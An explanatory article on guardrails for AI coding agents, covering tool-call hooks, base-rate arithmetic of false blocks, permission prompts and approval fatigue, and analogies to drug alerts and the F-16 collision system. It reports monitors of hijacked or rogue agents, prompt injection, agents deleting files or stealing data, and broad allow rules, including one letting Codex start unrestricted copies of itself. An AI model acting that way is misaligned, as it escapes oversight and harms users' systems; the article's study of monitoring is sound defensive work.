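# Guardrails for AI agents that stay silent until something is about to go wrong

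## What a guardrail does, and why rare harm makes false alarms common

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on a computer. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests to run a shell command, edit a file or fetch a web page. The software carries them out. A guardrail is a check outside the model's reasoning that can stop, change or question such an action. Developers add guardrails because agents sometimes delete the wrong files, send data where it should not go, or follow instructions that an attacker planted in a document. Building a good guardrail is difficult mostly because nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless, and the guardrail has to let those through while catching the few that are not.

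### Where a check can act

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clear out the old build and run the tests again. The agent's software sends the request and the conversation so far to the model. The model responds with a tool call, such as the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory and everything inside it. The software runs the command and returns the output to the model, which then proposes the next call, to run the tests. This cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, which ends the turn. A turn can include two actions or several hundred.

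A guardrail can prevent harm only between the proposal and the execution. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach hooks at this point, which are programs that the agent's software runs automatically. Anthropic's reference page for hooks uses the same deletion as its example. The software passes the proposed call to the hook as data. One filter admits only shell commands, and another admits only those that use `rm`, so for a command such as `npm test` the hook never starts. For the deletion it does start, finds `rm -rf` in the text and returns a denial. (The example is probably a false block, meaning a harmless action that the guardrail stops, since temporary build output is usually safe to delete.)

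A check on a command's result can't undo the command, which has already written its files and sent its requests. The check can still protect the next step, because a hook can replace the output that the model will read. For example, if a fetched web page contains planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, the check can attach a warning before the model reads the page.

Some harm shows only across several actions. An agent's job may include reading a file of passwords or uploading a file to an outside server, but doing the first and then the second may be theft. Claude Code therefore also runs hooks after each batch of calls and when the agent finishes its reply. A guardrail can also keep a count across the session, for example to halt it after too many denials. Other checks run after the session ends, when they can still detect a hijacked agent but can't stop it. *What Standard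 Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors of this kind, which score the records of finished sessions and send suspicious ones to an analyst.

The value of a detection also depends on when the alert comes. For *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) built a set of 9,429 coding-agent runs and marked the exact step at which each rogue run first departs from its task. They counted a detection as early if the alert came at that step or within three steps after it. A pattern-matching guardrail with 847 rules flagged 86% of the rogue runs, but only 23% of those detections were early, about what random timing would give. More than three-quarters of its alerts fired on harmless code before anything went wrong, and scoring by whole runs still counts those alerts as detections.

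### The verdicts

A check before a tool call can return one of four verdicts. It can allow the call, or deny it and give the model a reason so that the agent can try something else. It can also ask a person and hold the call until they answer, or only log the call and let it run.

Some toolkits divide these further. Strands Agents' *Interventions*, part of the documentation for a software kit for building agents, describes two more verdicts. "Guide" cancels the call and tells the model how to do it properly, for example by giving an email a subject line. "Transform" alters the call and lets it through. A transforming check might blank out social security numbers in an outgoing message and then let it be sent, whereas a plain denial would block the whole message.

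When several checks examine the same call, the strictest verdict applies. In both Claude Code and Strands Agents, a single denial overrides any number of approvals. False blocks therefore add up: ten independent checks that each stop 0.4% of harmless actions would together stop about 3.9% of them. A team that keeps adding rules can end up with a guardrail that blocks too many harmless actions, even if each rule rarely does.

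A Claude Code hook that finishes without output hasn't approved the call, which still goes through the ordinary permission rules and may be stopped there. A broken hook often has the same effect. If it crashes, times out or has a typo in its file path, Claude Code by default lets the call continue, which is called failing open. A setting makes the hook fail closed instead, so that every call it covers is blocked until somebody repairs it. Strands Agents offers the same choice for each check, and recommends failing closed for security checks and failing open for something like logging, where it matters more that the agent can carry on.

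### What it means for a guardrail to be invisible

A guardrail is invisible if, when nothing is wrong, it causes no interruptions, noticeable delays or lost tasks, and its record stays open to inspection. When there is harm to prevent, the guardrail should be as visible as necessary.

The record belongs in the definition because a broken guardrail is also silent. If a hook has a mistyped path and fails open, it may let a month of work through without blocking anything. That month looks the same as a month of good behaviour unless someone can look up which calls the hook examined and what it returned.

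Delay depends mostly on how much checking a harmless action goes through. Strands Agents runs its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first denial, so a fast check near the front can make a slow later one unnecessary. This saves time only on denied actions, because a harmless action goes through every check. For ordinary work, it helps more to keep irrelevant checks from starting, as the filters in Anthropic's example do. Checks that hang can also cause long delays. Claude Code, for example, gives most command hooks 600 seconds (ten minutes) before it cancels them.

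The clearest measurements of lost tasks come from robots and other embodied agents. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent completed 61.87% of its safe tasks without a guardrail, 59.20% with a guardrail that had a 2.68% false-alarm rate, and 45.15% with one that had a 26.76% rate. Nearly all the guardrails also slowed the agent. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, raised false alarms on 2.68% of safe cases when it worked at the perception stage, but on 18.39% when it checked the agent's detailed plans at a later stage. The benchmark's tentative explanation is that concrete plans contain verbs that look riskier out of context. The same could well be true of shell commands, many of which look alarming on their own.

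### The arithmetic of rare harm

Two rates describe the mistakes a guardrail makes. The false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. A user who has just been blocked wants to know how likely it is that the block was right. That probability is the guardrail's precision, the share of blocks that stopped something harmful. Precision depends on both error rates and on the base rate, which is how common harmful actions are.

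In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Its guardrail has a false-block rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, the figures that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives for a classifier that decides whether to allow tool calls in the user's place.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | about 8 | about 2 | 10 |
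| Harmless actions | about 40 | about 9,950 | 9,990 |
| All actions | about 48 | about 9,952 | 10,000 |

Of some 48 blocks, about 8 are right, so precision is about 17%. (That it equals the miss rate is a coincidence.) In general, with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false-block rate *f*,

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

The result surprises people because the guardrail is rather good. A harmful action is about 207 times as likely to trigger a block as a harmless one (83% against 0.4%). But harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so most blocks still fall on harmless actions. Catching every harmful action would raise precision only to 20%, while cutting the false-block rate tenfold, to 0.04%, would raise it to about 68%.

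The argument comes from computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to software that searches a computer's logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of forgetting how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. His journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagines a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records are intrusive. Even a detector that catches every intrusive record needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of them at that false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls to 58%. If it catches them all but the false-alarm rate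 rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. He acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions, but his conclusion holds even if they are changed considerably, provided that attacks stay rare.

Tests of agent guardrails can hide how common false alarms would be in practice, because they tend to contain far more harm than real work does. In eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. In their own experiment, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879, which means that it ranked a random hijacked session above a random clean one about 88% of the time. AUROC does not change with the share of sessions that are hijacked, but precision, the share of alerts that are correct, does. With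 2% of sessions hijacked, the detector's precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. It ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many clean sessions resembled attacks, so the false-alarm rate depends partly on the work being monitored. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports 97% to 99% precision in detecting failed runs on a test set where 87% of runs had failed, and warns that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

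A table in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows that when harm becomes ten times rarer, a defence's false-block rate must fall about tenfold to keep its precision the same. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of harmless interactions alone has a precision of 47.6% if one interaction in a hundred is an attack, but 8.3% if one in a thousand is. At the lower attack rate, it must leave 99.9% of harmless interactions alone to bring precision back to about 47%.

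Even a low false-block rate makes a false block likely over a long run. At a rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one false block in 500 harmless actions is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the expected number is two. The chance passes one half after about 173 actions.

This calculation assumes that false blocks are independent, which they probably are not. A guardrail that blocks one project's deployment script will tend to block it each time it runs, so false blocks will be concentrated in some runs and absent from others. One company described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* found a denial, right or wrong, in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. If false blocks were independent and occurred on 0.4% of actions, sessions of only about 26 actions would produce that figure. The company's sessions may have been short, its blocks may have clustered, or its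 work may have triggered the classifier less often. The 87% shows how small rates can add up over long runs, but it is a poor forecast for any particular team.

### When a block is worth its cost

It does not follow that a guardrail with 17% precision is a bad one. That depends on what the mistakes cost. Let *c* be the cost of a false block and *L* the cost of a harmful action that goes through, and let *p* be the probability, on the evidence the guardrail has, that the action in question is harmful. If the guardrail blocks, it wastes *c* whenever the action was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. If it allows the action, the expected cost is *pL*. Blocking is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

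*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

The derivation assumes that a correct block prevents the whole harm and wastes no time itself. If a false block wastes 2 minutes and a harm takes 1,000 minutes to repair, about two working days, the threshold for blocking is a 2/1,002 chance of harm, or about 0.2%. An action that is 99.7% likely to be harmless is therefore still worth stopping. At the threshold, the guardrail breaks even when it stops about 500 harmless actions for each harmful one.

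In the earlier example, only 17% of the guardrail's blocks are correct, but it still saves more than 8,000 minutes. Without it, the ten harmful actions would waste 10,000 minutes. With it, the 40 false blocks waste 80 minutes and the harmful actions it misses waste about 1,700, some twenty times as much. On these figures, the guardrail ought to be stricter if a stricter setting would add fewer than about 500 false blocks for each extra harmful action it caught. But blocking all 10,000 actions would waste 19,980 minutes, about twice as much as the harm itself, because the average action carries a 0.1% risk of harm and blocking saves time only when the risk is above 0.2%.

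High stakes justify many false blocks, so the loss from each one matters. The total loss is the number of false blocks multiplied by *c*, so halving *c* saves as much as halving the number. Reducing *c* also lowers the threshold for blocking. If a false block wastes 6 seconds instead of 2 minutes, the threshold falls from 0.2% to about 0.01%, and the guardrail can act on suspicions twenty times weaker. A designer who can't make the classifier more accurate may still have many ways to make its mistakes less disruptive.

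The formula's weak point is that it treats *c* as constant, even though people get used to false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but he cited studies of operators in power stations, mills and large ships, which seemed to indicate that most would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. People who have lost faith in a guardrail no longer examine its alerts properly, so the real cost of an alert includes any harmful action they approve as a result. The user may also switch the guardrail off, which in the example loses the entire saving. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* advises choosing the threshold from the number of alerts that the team can handle, which seems sounder than assuming a fixed cost per alert when the alerts go to people.

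Guardrails can also make better use of a limited number of interruptions. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking only high-value decision points, such as a large money transfer. Harm is more common among these actions than among actions in general, so the same detector has higher precision, and each catch is worth more. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses Axelsson's problem by changing the response, proposing waiting-time policies instead of acting on every signal. For an agent, waiting makes sense where damage builds up gradually or someone can reverse it, but it doesn't help against a command that wipes a database in one step.

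How much a false alarm disrupts work depends largely on how the guardrail responds. When it denies a call and returns a reason, the agent can usually find another way, and the delay can be as short as a few seconds. Anthropic says a false positive in that design results in "a single retry". If the guardrail asks a person instead, it interrupts their work, and if they have gone home for the night, the run can stop for ten hours until they return in the morning.

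## Asking a person before every action: permission prompts in coding agents

Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both began with a guardrail that leaves the decision to a person. Claude Code's Manual mode, as it is now called, asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. If the agent proposes to run a project's tests, for example, the user sees the command `npm test`, a short description and up to four options: approve it, approve it and stop being asked about commands that begin the same way, approve it and let a classifier decide from now on, or refuse it. Most read-only commands, such as `ls`, run without a prompt.

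Codex asks less often because it runs commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks they can reach. By default, it can edit files and run commands inside the project folder but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network (OpenAI, *Agent approvals & security*). These requests go to the user unless the settings name an automatic reviewer (OpenAI, *Sandbox*). Prompts are still frequent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user.

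In August 2026 Anthropic began opening new Claude Code sessions with the classifier instead, first on its individual and team plans and later for interactive sessions on every plan. Users can still choose Manual mode.

A system that asks for permission before every action flags every harmful action, but it also flags every harmless one, so its precision equals the base rate of harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, only one prompt in 1,000 matters. The software doesn't detect harm itself, so catching a harmful command depends on whether the person is still reading the prompts when that command comes up.

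### What approval rates show

Users approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people become less attentive when they have to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless.

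A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer who refused only harmful commands would approve 99.9% of all commands. Users who refuse 3% are refusing about 30 times as many as danger alone would justify, presumably because they dislike the agent's approach or want to add an instruction. Safety depends on whether users refuse the harmful commands, which the approval rate doesn't measure. The rise from 93% to 97% also doesn't show that users became less attentive, because Anthropic doesn't describe the sample behind either figure, and the mix of users and commands may have changed between them.

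The comparison with plans is more informative because it shows that Claude Code's users don't agree to everything they see. But rejecting a plan is an ordinary part of revising it. The option is labelled "No, keep planning", and the user then explains what to change. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a command that runs the tests. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 65% of developers said they step in while an agent is working because it has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Much of the 39% is therefore probably due to the quality of the plan, and is weak evidence of whether people notice danger.

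Plans are also easier to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give the reviewer the most information, while the most common prompt, a raw one-line command, gives the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so even someone who reads the prompt carefully may not know what the command will do.

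### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

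The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

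Judging by the table, using both checks together would add little. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, a gain of about half a percentage point. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to spot too.

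People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people instead of tracking the same people as they tired. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, part of the drop is due to differences between testers. Fatigue during the session also can't explain why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, misunderstood the command, or thought it was safe.

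The study's main weakness is that the testers were working on someone else's code. They were paid to get through a task in a test environment, and may reasonably have assumed that nothing there could do real harm. A developer who sees a command aimed at her own production database has much more reason to stop. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making the classifier the default. And the experiment scored only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have got 100%. Frequent refusals probably don't explain the classifier's lead, since it stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test, but the comparison doesn't include how often the testers refused harmless commands.

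The gap of 75 percentage points is so large that a gap would probably remain even after correcting for considerable bias. Evidence from real work points the same way, though more weakly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users had chosen their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

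People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software business, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaches. Their task was very different from that of Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money, and anyone could judge the actions, such as announcing publicly that the user was travelling. A coding agent's prompts are far more numerous, harder to read and hardly ever about anything harmful.

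Another part of Yan's study suggests that people don't necessarily pay more attention when they see fewer prompts. One group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, yet this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the participants who reviewed every action by hand. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made them trust the assistant more, though the groups' interfaces differed in several ways and the study wasn't designed to separate the causes.

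### How users escape the prompts

Users can stop the prompts with allow rules. If they choose "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository. They can also write broader rules themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

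A rule that lets the agent run a code formatter does little harm, but other rules remove most of the protection. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as `python` or `node`, which runs whatever code it receives. An agent that can start Python without asking can also delete files or send data without asking, because it can put those steps in a script. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear what these are percentages of. Nearly half of active users had rules this broad if the percentages cover all active users, or about a quarter if they cover only those who had written rules.

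Users can also accidentally allow far more than they intended. Anthropic warns about this with tools that set up a development environment and then run a command inside it. For one such tool, the rule `devbox run *` also matches `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips nearly all permission prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Some of these sessions presumably ran in isolated environments, where the agent can't damage anything important. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for such environments. The equivalent setting in Codex, nicknamed `--yolo`, removes both the prompts and the sandbox.

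OpenAI found the same habits in its internal traffic. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of users let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox, though they give no percentage. They also found a settings file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which lets Codex start another Codex session with no restrictions. These users work at the company that makes the agent, so they probably knew the risks.

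*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases actions had been approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information (a few cases involved both). The paper argues that users accept the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that commercial agents often offer only one other alternative to answering prompts, an automatic reviewer that the user may have little control over.

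The 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment doesn't account for commands that run without a prompt, because every tester saw the permission prompt for the dangerous command. In ordinary use, the same command might match an allow rule or come up in a session without prompts, so nobody would have the chance to refuse it.

### What developers report

Many developers who review their agents' code carefully still approve some actions without much thought. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of action, and found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or outside services, at 36%. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of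 action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some kind of action, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of a problem. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that some developers may have moved their attention from the prompts to the agent's output, since 57% said they watched the output and stepped in when necessary. But developers who read diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive kinds of action without a close look. Diffs may help by giving people something concrete to check.

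These are self-reported habits, and the survey didn't cover allow rules. Approving a familiar command at a glance can also be sensible. Only 203 of the 583 submissions passed screening, so the sample may not be typical of developers who use agents.

People may also overestimate how carefully they read permission prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 107 others. In the survey, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% of survey respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

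### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have had a similar problem for decades with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations. Doctors who disagree with a warning can usually override it. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

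Many of these overrides are correct. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, found that clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts. The researchers judged about 53% of those overrides appropriate, ranging from 12% for kidney function warnings to 92% for allergy warnings. An override rate therefore reflects both good judgement and fatigue, much as Claude Code's 97% approval rate does, and only a review of individual cases can separate the two.

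Sorting alerts by severity seems to make clinicians more likely to accept them. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One presented its alerts by level of severity and blocked the most dangerous combinations, while the other treated all alerts alike. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and 34% at the second, but a block guarantees acceptance. The moderately severe alerts are a better comparison. Clinicians accepted 29% of those at the first hospital and 10% at the second. The study wasn't a trial, so other differences between the hospitals may explain some of the gap.

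### The case for asking a person

A permission prompt means that a particular person has agreed to the action. If an agent wipes a customer's records, the company can find out who approved the command and what they knew. A log of automatic decisions would also help, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions. Making someone responsible protects people less well when that person can't understand what they are approving. In the same survey, 46% worried about taking the blame for code that they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs, and developers who approve an obscure command are in much the same position.

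The user also knows things that a classifier has to infer. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. The user can settle that question by reading the prompt. Careful reviewers do stop strange requests. One practitioner Salerno and colleagues interviewed described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, and said that they question every deletion and prefer to do the justified ones themselves.

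Someone who reads every command carefully may well catch more harmful actions than a classifier that misses 17% of them. Anthropic says that for such a person, switching from manual approval to the classifier is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because it measured the average behavior of paid testers, not how well an attentive engineer protects a system she is responsible for.

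Whether a prompt is worth the interruption depends on how often the reviewer catches harm. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that each harm takes 1,000 minutes to repair. The average action then carries an expected loss of one minute, and the prompt saves whatever share of that minute the reviewer catches. In general, with base rate *b*, cost of harm *L* and cost per prompt *c*, the prompts pay for themselves if the reviewer's catch rate *r* satisfies

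*r* > *c* / (*bL*).

Participants in Yan's study who approved everything by hand spent about 8 seconds on each prompt. To justify that time, a reviewer has to catch more than 8/60 of harmful actions, or about 13%. Anthropic's testers caught almost exactly that share on average, and far less after 50 prompts. The estimate favors prompts because it ignores broken concentration and the hours an agent may spend waiting for an answer.

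If the prompts cover only actions that are ten times as likely to be harmful, the reviewer needs to catch just 1.3% of the harm for the prompts to break even. Claude Code lets users set this up with an ask rule, for example for commands that deploy software. The prompt then appears even when the classifier handles everything else. Many developers seem to want this kind of prompt. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

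## The F-16's ground collision system: deciding how late to intervene

A guardrail can also interrupt people less by acting later. In September 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The system does not intervene until the jet is about to hit the ground. It then takes over the controls, rolls the jet upright, pulls it into a climb and returns control to the pilot.

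The F-16's ground collision system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working jet hits the ground because the pilot doesn't see the danger or can't respond. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in a task or unconscious from the force of a tight turn. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports that these accidents caused a quarter of the US Air Force's fighter losses over forty years and were the leading cause of deaths in its fighters.

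### Why warnings weren't enough

Engineers tried warnings first. The F-16 had six warning systems before Auto GCAS, but Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to notice it, understand it and pull up. A pilot diving at a target on purpose is often still in full control that early, so the warning is a nuisance. Pilots learned to ignore the warnings or switched them off. Pilots who had passed out couldn't respond, and some conscious pilots missed warnings because they were overloaded or concentrating on something else. Griffin and colleagues add that extra training didn't prevent these accidents either.

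An automatic recovery can start later than a warning because nobody has to react first. Waiting also makes false alarms rarer, since pilots who are in control pull up in the meantime. Suppose that in one of 10,000 dives the pilot has passed out. An alarm that sounds while all 10,000 jets are still descending has a precision of 0.01%. If it sounds only when two jets are still descending, one with the unconscious pilot and one whose pilot is pulling up late, its precision is 50%. Precision rises because nearly all the harmless dives have ended by then, even though the alarm is no better at detecting unconscious pilots.

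### The order of the requirements

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. Griffin and colleagues explain that when two requirements conflict, the higher one always takes precedence. If a recovery might damage the aircraft or keep the pilot from carrying out the mission, the system becomes inactive.

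The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that avoiding collisions is the system's last priority because pilots turn off an automatic system that constantly interferes, and it then has no benefit. Unwanted recoveries can also distract or disorient a pilot, which is itself dangerous. F-16 pilots can disable Auto GCAS and can stop a recovery at any time, according to Airforce Technology.

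Doing no harm comes first because a system that takes over the flight controls could itself cause a crash. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a set of slides by NASA's project manager, allows a recovery only with "reasonable certainty" that it won't make the situation worse. Monitors in the flight control system therefore check the other components, some of which may run on hardware without a backup, and prevent a recovery if something is wrong. Auto GCAS fails open, so the pilot keeps control of the jet but loses the protection.

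### Predicting the recovery

Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery started now. The recovery is a fixed sequence, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). The prediction includes the delay before the jet responds and the climb after the pull-up.

The system then checks a stored map of ground heights. It usually scans a fan-shaped area ahead of the jet, and this area bends into any turn. In a steep dive it scans an octagon instead, because the jet could leave the dive in any direction. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which gives a side profile of the terrain ahead. If any part of the predicted recovery path would touch this profile, the system commands the recovery.

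The test uses the recovery path instead of the jet's current path. If a jet is diving straight at a mountain but a pull-up would still clear the ridge, Auto GCAS does nothing.

The first version, from the mid-1980s, used a radar altimeter that measured only the distance to the ground directly below, so it couldn't detect a cliff ahead. The designers switched to digital maps in 1992. Maps have errors too, and the flight tests measured how much the map, the navigation system and the autopilot each contributed to the total error.

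### How late to act

Skoog measures lateness by available reaction time, which is how much longer the jet could delay its recovery and still clear the ground. A height of 1,000 feet may be enough to recover from a shallow descent but not from a steep dive. Available reaction time accounts for the jet's speed, dive angle and performance, so one threshold can work in very different situations.

To choose the threshold, the designers measured when pilots would object to a recovery. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. The designers' "nuisance budget" was the time between the point where a recovery stops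 being a nuisance and the last point where the hardest possible recovery would just clear the ground.

Burns said that pilots didn't want to get within about 1.5 seconds of the ground, so her team designed Auto GCAS to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of available reaction time left. If the two figures use the same scale, the system waits 0.7 to 1.25 seconds after a pilot would normally have pulled up. The gap would be smaller if the 1.5 seconds is time to impact, as the magazine describes it. When the system acts, a pilot has too little time left to recover unaided, but a computer has enough.

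The system can wait this long only because its recovery is abrupt. A gentler pull-up would have to start earlier, when more pilots would still be diving on purpose. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) make this point in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study for the US aviation regulator of similar systems for light aircraft, whose autopilots generally stay below 2 g. Their early flight tests suggest that choosing among several escape paths can partly make up for a weaker pull-up. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* takes the same approach for heavy aircraft, which, unlike the F-16, lack the thrust to rely on a single recovery.

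Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to their trust in the system. The pilots liked the 5 g pull-up, which matched their training, and the two arrows on the cockpit display that move toward each other as a recovery approaches. But test pilots may be more comfortable with such a system than ordinary squadron pilots. The researchers warn that pilots could misuse the arrows to fly closer to the ground, or take more risks because they expect Auto GCAS to save them.

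### Test flights and service record

Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports that the main test campaign took 103 flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives totals of 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries. That is roughly 11 recoveries an hour, but the crews triggered recoveries on purpose, so the rate doesn't show how often the system intervenes unnecessarily.

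Skoog's plan tested separately for unwanted recoveries, first in set manoeuvres, then in freer flying and finally in an operational assessment. For the runs that recreated accidents over smooth terrain, the crews would simulate each run and begin with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time, then reduce it to 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if they reached their comfort limit. Even 1.5 seconds is more than the system leaves in service, so the case for intervening that late rested partly on simulation.

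Lyons and colleagues give a design target of preventing up to 98% of historical accidents. Griffin and colleagues report that tests showed the system could have prevented every past F-16 accident of this kind in which the landing gear was up. LeClair and colleagues, some of whom had tested the system on the F-16 and F-35, still expect some nuisance activations on military jets because of technical limits and the demands of combat flying.

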